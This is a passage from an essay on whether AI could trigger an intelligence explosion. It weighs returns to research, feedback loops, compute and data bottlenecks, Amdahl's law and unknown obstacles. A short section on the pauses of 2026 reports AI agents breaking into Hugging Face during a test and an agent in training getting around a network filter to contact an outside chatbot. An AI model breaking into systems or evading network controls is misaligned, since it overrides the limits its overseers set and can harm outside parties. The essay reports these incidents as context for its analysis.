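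Thorstad uses this 18-fold rise in research effort from 1971 to 2014 as evidence against an intelligence explosion. But better chips do not create more human researchers, and an intelligence explosion depends on what would happen if they did. We can estimate this from the same figures, though the calculation is not a result of the paper. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled 21.5 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled about 4.2 times. The return to research was therefore about 5, far above the tipping point of 1.

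Each doubling of density took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. If the number of researchers had also doubled with every doubling of density, each would have taken 57 percent as long as the one before. With the first taking two years, all the doublings together would have taken less than five. These figures assume no duplicated effort. With a λ of 0.5, the total would have been a little over eight years.

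Chips did not do the research, and part of it was building production lines and running test wafers through them, which faster thinking would speed up only partly. But ideas in this industry did not become harder to find fast enough to have stopped a feedback loop.

A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right word. A late doubling adds millions of times as much density as an early one, so the commenter was not surprised that it took some 25 times as many researchers, and found it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case.

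There is also some doubt that ideas become harder to find in the economy as a whole. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that when a product becomes too difficult to improve, entrepreneurs can replace it with a new one that is easier to improve. If the number of product lines grows with the population, research productivity can fall for every product without falling overall. This may apply to AI, where developers who exhaust one training method can turn to another, as in Kurzweil's chain of S-curves.

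### Estimates for software

Software matters most to the case for a fast intelligence explosion because a company can run a better algorithm on its existing chips without waiting for a new factory. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods for estimating returns to research, and researchers at Epoch AI have applied such methods to several kinds of software. Ideas become harder to find in software too, so a fixed number of human programmers would not keep improving it exponentially.

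In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. In their example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two require only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continues, all the doublings fit into 8 months.

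The table lists the estimates of the return to research that Eth and Davidson collected. The last column, calculated from those estimates, gives the time each doubling takes as a percentage of the time the previous one took, if machines did all the research without duplicating one another's work.

| Field | Return to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |
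| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), use of data | 1.6 | 77% |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 | 61% |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 59% |
| Graphics processors | about 5 | 57% |
| Computing hardware in general | about 7 | 55% |

The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this field could lie on either side of the tipping point. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It comes from comparing a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States. Eth and Davidson warn that their figures for hardware may be somewhat too high.

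Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is a return of 1 to 4. They put it above most of the direct estimates because those count only efficiency. An AI system can also gain abilities that no amount of spending could get from earlier systems, and developers can improve a finished model with further training and better tools. They think each of these could as much as double the return. Neither adjustment is based on a measurement, and without them the estimates for AI are much closer to 1.

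Progress could be fast even with a return below 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and that a huge number of AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took a month and the return was 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in under a year. They compare this to the present yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined. With a return of 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

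All these estimates depend on how researchers measure effort. Epoch's analysis of image recognition counts people, but the computing power available for experiments was also growing. Suppose efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles and computing power quadruples. Counting only the researchers gives a return of 1.6. If people and computing power contribute equally, research effort rises 2.8-fold and the return is barely above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges again extended below it, and Ho and Whitfill considered the data on both research effort and results very imperfect.

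With so little data, forecasts of the size of an explosion are largely guesses. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a probability of about 60 percent that, after full automation, an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed by 2029. The typical AI expert gave a probability of 20 percent, and the typical superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 percent.

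### Loops that pass through several industries

Jafari and colleagues add up feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain themselves. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) do something similar for a network of research sectors that improve one another in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* For example, suppose a 1 percent improvement in software or hardware makes progress 0.6 percent faster in its own field and 0.5 percent faster in the other. Progress in either field alone would die out, but their combined strength is 1.1, which is above 1, so growth accelerates.

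The combined strength depends on each field helping the other. If better chips speed up software research but better software doesn't speed up chip research, the combined strength drops back to 0.6. With many sectors, the combined strength is the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities, and growth is explosive when it is above 1.

The network also includes the economy, since higher output pays for more research. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI, growth becomes singular within six years if AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the research in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The simulation does not establish when, or whether, AI will do all software research.

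### An estimate of the loop's present strength

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. Their question is whether AI has reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the computing power for training and all other outside inputs stay the same. They multiply three elasticities:

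1. The return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency rises in the long run when research effort rises by 1 percent.
2. The response of research effort to better AI.
3. The response of AI capability to higher algorithmic efficiency.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the elasticities is above 1. If AI did all the research, and more efficient algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips, the last two elasticities would multiply to 1. Even with full automation, then, acceleration would sustain itself only if the return to research were above 1, which is the condition Eth and Davidson use.

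Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research from growth rates. In a 2024 study they use, algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. The staff of leading AI companies and the world's stock of AI chips also roughly tripled each year. Results and effort thus grew at the same rate, which gives a return of 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and treat each point as one unit. Across many models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training computation grows by a factor of 2.7, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise the index as much as an equivalent increase in computation, so the third elasticity is 6.5.

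There are almost no data on how research effort responds to better AI, so researchers have calculated how large the response would have to be to keep the feedback going. With a return of 1, the required response is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point more would have to make research 15 percent more productive. Over time, that extra research would make algorithms about 15 percent more efficient, raising the next model's score by another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

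Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the staff would have become about nine times as productive.

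On these figures, the feedback loop has a little over half the strength it needs to keep going. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and both numbers could easily be wrong.

### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

The 15 percent threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite other studies, whose estimates for the most advanced models range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table repeats the calculation for these rates, with the other assumptions unchanged. The last column shows how much the index would rise each year if training computation also grew 4.5-fold a year, in line with its long-run trend.

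| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point | Yearly rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 16 points |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 17 points |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 18 points |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 25 points |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the threshold drops to 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent, and AI would already be in self-sustaining acceleration. But the index should then have risen by about 25 points a year, and Epoch has measured 14 or 15. The lower rates of algorithmic improvement fit the index better, which is some reason to prefer a threshold near 15 percent, though there are few public data on training computation since 2024.

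The return could also be lower than 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort at AI companies now grows much faster than threefold a year and algorithms don't improve faster to match, the return is lower and the threshold higher. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know how much the companies spend on it.

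Another assumption is that better algorithms can substitute for computing power without limit. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many advances in algorithms help large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, an improvement has no effect until a company has enough computing power to exploit it. Capability would then level off if computing power stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that developers looked for algorithms suited to large models because they expected more computing power each year. They might have found different algorithms if computing power had been fixed.

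The estimate of 9 percent is probably too high as an average. It relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. Engineers' work is also only one input to research. If salaries make up a third of the cost and computing power the rest, engineers who are four times as productive raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

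Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the response, which also suggests that the threshold is some way off. An older study implies that one more index point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers of the previous quality. The gain in research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of its research budget that a company spends on running AI. To gain 15 percent, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI if the higher figure is right, and practically all of it if the lower one is. The study dates from 2023 and combines results from different tasks and models, so its figures may no longer hold.

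But the average since early 2025 may hide a recent increase. Suppose AI doubled the productivity of research over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled it again over the last 4. The average would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last 4 would have added 19 percent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models were hardly any use to researchers, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

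The estimate also leaves out the money that AI brings in. Better AI attracts revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data to improve AI further. Including this loop would make the threshold easier to reach. Cunningham and colleagues omit it mainly for simplicity and because it works more slowly. The loop's strength depends on whose budgets are included. AI companies raise more money as their models improve, but in a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

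Even if the product of the elasticities rises above 1, it may not stay there. AI may speed up work on only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Suppose AI can improve a step that takes up half of a training run's computation, but not the rest. Perfecting that step would double the run's efficiency and then contribute nothing more. Some steps also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows.

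Acceleration could also be limited to the skills that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so medicine could lag far behind programming, as Ord also warns. A narrow acceleration might still spread, for example if a system discovered how to build models that learn from very few examples.

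### Measures of AI's contribution to AI research

AI companies publish several measures of how much their systems contribute to research. Each has some bearing on the missing elasticity, but none measures it. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* found that each engineer finished about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This shows that the way engineers work has changed a great deal. It is much weaker evidence about the pace of research, because AI can write long programs of little value, and a short change to a training method can matter more than thousands of lines.

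OpenAI's 100-fold increase is better evidence in one respect, because computing power is expensive and researchers compete for it. The company presumably expects AI coding to be worth more than the experiments it displaces. But the share cannot exceed 100 percent, so it was at most 1 percent at the start of the six months. OpenAI did not report the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01 percent to only 1 percent.

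Anthropic also compared its models with its own researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. This matters because judgement about which experiments are worth running is often named as the part of research that AI would take over last. However, the 64 percent figure does not measure how much faster the research goes, since the time saved by a better decision can range from an afternoon to a year.

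Productivity surveys come closest to measuring the quantity in the model, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In 2025, METR randomly decided, for each task, whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI models are now far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust later surveys, including the one behind the fourfold gain.

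Tests in which AI does research by itself have given mixed results. According to the companies' system cards, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on program optimization problems, but rarely succeed at complex debugging. In a study with more than 100 language researchers, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with those of human researchers. Such ideas still have to be made to work, however, and when Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI attempt four research projects by itself, they found weaknesses both in its judgement and in how it carried out the work.

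Optimization problems suit AI because every attempt gets a score that shows at once whether a change has helped. But Cunningham and colleagues report that systems working on such problems by themselves may quickly run into diminishing returns. One explanation is that a system soon uses up the improvements it is able to find. If so, it could outperform people who have 40 hours and still contribute little to a year-long project.

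An experiment could measure the missing elasticity more directly. An AI company could randomly assign its research teams to models that differ by a few index points and compare how much progress they make. It could also give the teams different amounts of computing power to find out whether that limits them. Cunningham and colleagues say that experiments with staff and computing power would be expensive, so they suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

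## Known and unknown bottlenecks

Doubling the number of researchers, human or artificial, does little to speed up a company whose experiments are already waiting for computing time. Such a bottleneck could stall acceleration even if the return to research is high. The third premise of joint arrival is that no bottleneck stalls acceleration too early.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. If 90 percent of the running time becomes instantaneous, the other 10 percent still takes as long as before, so the program runs ten times as fast and no faster. Amdahl's law gives the general case:

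Speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets.

The law applies to any process whose steps follow one another. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 for writing code, 30 for running experiments and 10 for deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding 100 times as fast, the whole project takes 40.6 days, which makes it about two and a half times as fast. Making the coding instantaneous would save only another 0.6 days, while halving the time spent on experiments would save 15.

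Amdahl's limit holds only while the slow share of the work stays the same. If people must do 10 percent of the work, it can speed up at most tenfold, but if AI learns to do enough of that to leave them 1 percent, the limit rises to a hundredfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that each 1 percent improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage. Researchers can also change how they work, for example by thinking longer and running fewer experiments, but how much that helps depends on whether thinking can replace experiments.

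### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as with butter and margarine. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as with cars and petrol. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs used changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Inputs are complements if this elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

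The table shows how output changes when one of two equally important inputs grows and the other stays fixed. It uses the standard constant-elasticity formula, and output starts at 1.

| Growth of one input | Elasticity 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 6.0 | 17 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million-fold | 2.0 | 7.8 | 88 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
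| Without limit | 2 | 8 | 512 | no limit | no limit |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same numbers as Amdahl's law when half of the running time is sped up. Any elasticity below 1 sets a ceiling, but the ceiling is a doubling at 0.5 and a 512-fold increase at 0.9. Two inputs can therefore be complements without creating an early bottleneck.

### Weak links in the economy

Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their main model, production consists of many complementary tasks, so the tasks that improve least limit total output. They take this from the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming is the standard example. Machines made food cheap, people spent the savings on other things, and further progress in farming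 now adds little to growth.

In one simulation, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Automation approaches 100 percent, but the economy settles into steady exponential growth, and workers still receive about two thirds of all income. The few tasks left to people are essential and expensive, so most of the money is spent on those tasks.

Research works similarly in the model. If machines take over only some research tasks and automation then stops, research output rises but its long-run growth rate does not, because the number of researchers still limits it. If machines keep taking over tasks, the growth rate rises too, because the same people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Full automation of research can produce singular growth if ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

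When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough to produce a singularity. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and a singularity occurs if a 1 percent increase in knowledge raises output by more than half a percent. The same degree of automation would not produce a singularity if the tasks were complements, with an elasticity below 1.

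They also consider a superintelligence that makes some tasks infinitely productive. Output then depends entirely on the other tasks, which natural laws may constrain. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how much heat they can turn into work.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that machines have to take over the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates, so the large gains come late. Past automation was also gradual. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, preliminary estimates by Jones and Tonetti (2026) show that machines' productivity at a given task in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. Productivity at a task therefore grows faster once it is automated, but the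 economy has automated tasks one at a time.

These arguments concern the growth of total output, not changes in people's lives. Coey (2025) points out that weak links could keep growth low while AI transforms large parts of the economy and raises living standards. If software, tuition and medical advice became nearly free but housing and nursing did not, growth statistics might look ordinary even though daily life had changed a great deal. Weak links also matter less as automation nears completion. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research.

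### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a change in economic data. He counts growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity. In his model, this happens if computers and software can substitute for labour with an elasticity above 1. For example, if the elasticity is 1.25 and capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year, growth explodes after about 70 years. Wages also soar, but almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

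Nordhaus applied six tests to the United States, mostly with data up to about 2014.

| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour are substitutes | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
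| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly | Negative |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | It rose slowly | Positive |
| Hidden progress in computing appears as productivity growth in other industries | No broad increase | Negative |

He then extended the two positive trends. In his model, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income, which would happen around 2100 at the recent rate. Information technology would take more than a century to reach a similar share of capital. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

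Nordhaus also examined 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of people's budgets, which slowed growth in consumption by about 0.1 percent a year. But information technology's share rose as its prices fell, which gives some support to Quiggin's view in 2005 that demand for computing was slightly elastic.

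The tests are better at showing that a transformation has not happened than at predicting when one will. A straight-line forecast assumes a constant rate of change, whereas under the singularity hypothesis the rate increases. An intelligence explosion could also begin inside a few AI companies and affect national statistics only later. The data end before the first large language models. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the same six indicators.

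Newer evidence on productivity is mixed. Fortune (2026) quotes Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who noted that output in American information and communication industries had risen while employment fell, and credited AI with a large contribution. However, The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that workers used generative AI in only 5.7 percent of working hours in mid-2025. By Amdahl's law, even if the work done in those hours had become instantaneous, the economy's output would have risen by only about 6 percent. Usage has probably grown since, but the calculation shows that a technology must be widely used before it can greatly increase total output.

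### Computing power for experiments

Computing power, which companies need to test ideas, may be a bottleneck in AI research itself. If experiments and thought are complements, a million artificial researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon have more ideas than they could try. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between experiments and thought at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

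Whitfill and Wu first worked out what different values of the elasticity would imply for an explosion without additional chips. If the elasticity is above 1, a return to research above 1 is enough. If it is exactly 1 and computing makes up half of research effort, the return has to be above 2. If it is below 1, an explosion happens only if ideas become easier to find as knowledge grows. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to cause one, which they find fairly implausible.

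They checked how companies reacted as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. When they measured computing power in calculations, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so computing and labor were strong substitutes. When they measured it in experiments close to the size of the largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that computing and labor are perfect complements.

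The two results conflict because calculations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest models need ten times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Over the decade, computing took a growing share of research spending. If its price was falling, companies were substituting it for people. If its price was rising faster than salaries, they were spending more on it because people could not replace it.

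Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 observations, each for one company in one year. To estimate how much computing went to research, Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The second estimate therefore assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could be badly wrong. The first is also doubtful, because if calculations were the right measure, taking the size of the largest models into account should have made no difference.

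*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on this bottleneck as mixed. Much depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a test at one thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand small tests with the resources needed for one full-size test. AI that designs better tests could ease the bottleneck further.

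### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments may be misleading, however. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. Combined with estimates from other studies, all the improvements they tested accounted for less than a hundredfold gain.

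Much of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help large models more than small ones. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gives an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data added another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes accounted for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

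They also found that the measured rate of progress depends on the model used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same type of modern model every year with more computing power each time. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but it does not grow at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, because the company has only increased the computing power.

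This weakens the case for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips in two ways. Part of the measured progress in software came from growth in hardware and would stop if hardware stopped growing. Researchers could also overlook an advance like the Transformer if its advantage does not show up in a small test. However, a leading AI company already has enough computing power to benefit from many improvements that need large scale.

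The 352-fold figure is uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while leading models in 2023 had many billions. The study also doesn't cover the reasoning models of 2024 and later, which gained much of their ability through reinforcement learning.

### Data, chip factories and electricity

Language models learn from text written by people, and the supply is limited. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of good data among the possible bottlenecks, but also cite an argument that most improvements in algorithms let a model learn more from the same data. AI can also produce new training material, especially in mathematics and programming, where a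 computer can check the answers. Data about the physical world, such as how patients respond to a drug, is harder to replace.

Chip production responds slowly to demand. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. Such factories depend on lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can make. If an intelligence explosion needed more chips, its pace would be limited by how fast people can build these factories, at least until robots can build them faster.

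Electricity limits how many chips can run. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. If their consumption doubled every year, it would equal the world's total 2024 consumption after about six years. New power plants and transmission lines often take longer than that to plan and build.

More efficient chips would ease the electricity shortage. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for one calculation has fallen about 10-trillion-fold since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. After such a large improvement, it is risky to treat today's electricity supply as a fixed limit on computing, but efficiency is now improving much more slowly than companies want to expand their computing capacity.

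### Physical limits on computation

Efficiency also has a physical limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Jafari and colleagues combine this principle with limits on memory and communication to set a ceiling on how fast a data centre with a given power supply can improve an AI system.

Current computers are far from this limit. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules for one low-precision calculation, over 200 million times the minimum for erasing a bit. A calculation erases many bits, so the real margin is smaller. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory use less energy than this minimum.

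The practical limit for present technology is much closer. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that conventional silicon processors could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. That is between seven and eight doublings, while Kurzweil's million-fold expansion of intelligence needs 20. The remaining factor of 5,000 would have to come from better algorithms, more electricity or a different kind of computer. Physics therefore does not rule out machines well above the human level, but Kurzweil's schedule depends on inventions that nobody has yet made.

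### Results that are hard to check

AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers. Elsewhere, checking a result can take longer than producing it. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form a computer could verify, which took until 2014.

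Mathematicians can now get around the bottleneck in this case by asking AI for proofs that a computer can check, which removes most of the delay. No such method exists for judging whether a research programme is worth ten years of work. Jones makes a similar point about his own field, where computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert.

### Political limits and the pauses of 2026

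Companies and governments can also choose to slow down. In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one type of training. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra*. In September, an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused most other work with tool-using versions of its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

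So far the delays have been short, and competition limits them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its progress, but President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Short pauses would matter more if research became faster. A two-week pause lengthens a six-month model generation by about 8 percent, but a one-month generation by about 50 percent. More capable agents may also do more damage when they escape control, giving companies and governments stronger reasons to pause. Political limits could therefore tighten as AI improves, whereas chip shortages tend to ease over time.

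### The argument from unknown bottlenecks

All the bottlenecks so far are ones that somebody has identified. The argument from unknown bottlenecks concerns the rest:

1. Forecasters estimate the chance of a singularity by listing what must go right and judging how likely each item is.
2. They can list only the obstacles that they have thought of.
3. Ambitious technologies have often run into obstacles that forecasters missed or badly underestimated.
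4. A forecast based on the list alone is therefore too confident.

Strong desire for the outcome does not weaken the argument. A treatment that stopped ageing would be worth trillions of dollars, so many people will try to develop one, but its value is not evidence that biology allows it. People who want something may also look less carefully for reasons it could fail.

Supersonic travel is a good example of the third step. In the 1960s, Boeing expected supersonic jets to take over long-distance passenger travel, and designed its 747 so that airlines could then turn it into a freighter. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. In 1973, the price of oil rose sharply and the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Engineers already knew about sonic booms but had underestimated how much the public would object.

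Nuclear power had a similar history. In 1954, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s, officials expected the US to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Construction costs and safety requirements had risen, and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than expected. France built reactors to a few standard designs and came to get about three quarters of its electricity from them, so physics did not prevent the US from building more.

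In both cases the technology worked but stalled because of cost, regulation and public opinion. But two failures do not show how common failure is, since it is easy to pick examples of failure or success. Forecasters also predict barriers that are soon overcome.

AI tests supply several recent cases. In November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, to resist AI for at least several years. Epoch AI added a still harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

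ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a best AI score of 0.5 percent when it released the test in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with standard software when the foundation tested it in September.

Developers overcame these barriers in areas where a program can score every attempt and they can try again within minutes. Supersonic flight and nuclear power stalled because of factors outside any laboratory's control. If this difference holds more generally, unknown obstacles are more likely to delay changes to factories, hospitals and human bodies than to stop AI from getting better at mathematics and programming.

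### Whether effort can remove any bottleneck

One reply to the argument is that people will deal with unknown bottlenecks as they appear. Removing a bottleneck is valuable, so it attracts money and talent. In 2023, AI chips were scarce partly because few factories could join processors to their memory, and TSMC roughly doubled its capacity to do this within about a year. If AI becomes a capable engineer, companies could assign millions of copies to the next shortage.

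This makes it unlikely that a bottleneck will last for decades if more effort can remove it. But some steps take a fixed time. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory while machines build it up layer by layer. More money pays for more production lines, but the first chip of a new design does not arrive any sooner. Testing a treatment for ageing on people also takes a fixed time, because they have to grow older before anyone knows whether it works.

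By Amdahl's law, such steps limit how much the whole process can speed up. If a new generation of chips takes 24 months to develop and three of those are factory time, faster design work can speed up development at most eightfold. Researchers can sometimes avoid a fixed step. Biologists used to spend months or years determining a protein's structure in the laboratory, whereas DeepMind's AlphaFold program now predicts many structures in minutes. But researchers could trust its predictions only because they had decades of laboratory results to train and test it on.

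### How unknown obstacles should change a forecast

The possibility of unknown obstacles does not justify a forecast that a singularity will never happen. The same objection could have been made to any ambitious technology, including aeroplanes and Moon rockets, which were built anyway. An obstacle can stop a technology permanently only if nobody can ever remove or avoid it. For example, supersonic passenger travel may return, because in 2025 President Trump ordered an end to the American ban on supersonic flight over land.

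Suppose a forecaster considers only the known obstacles and gives a singularity a 50 percent chance by 2045 and a 95 percent chance by 2075. Suppose also that there is an even chance of a serious unknown obstacle, which would be equally likely to delay the singularity by 10 years, delay it by 30 years or stop it permanently. These numbers are invented, but they show how unknown obstacles change the forecast.

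| Singularity by | Known obstacles only | Unknown obstacles included |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 10% | 5% |
| 2045 | 50% | 27% |
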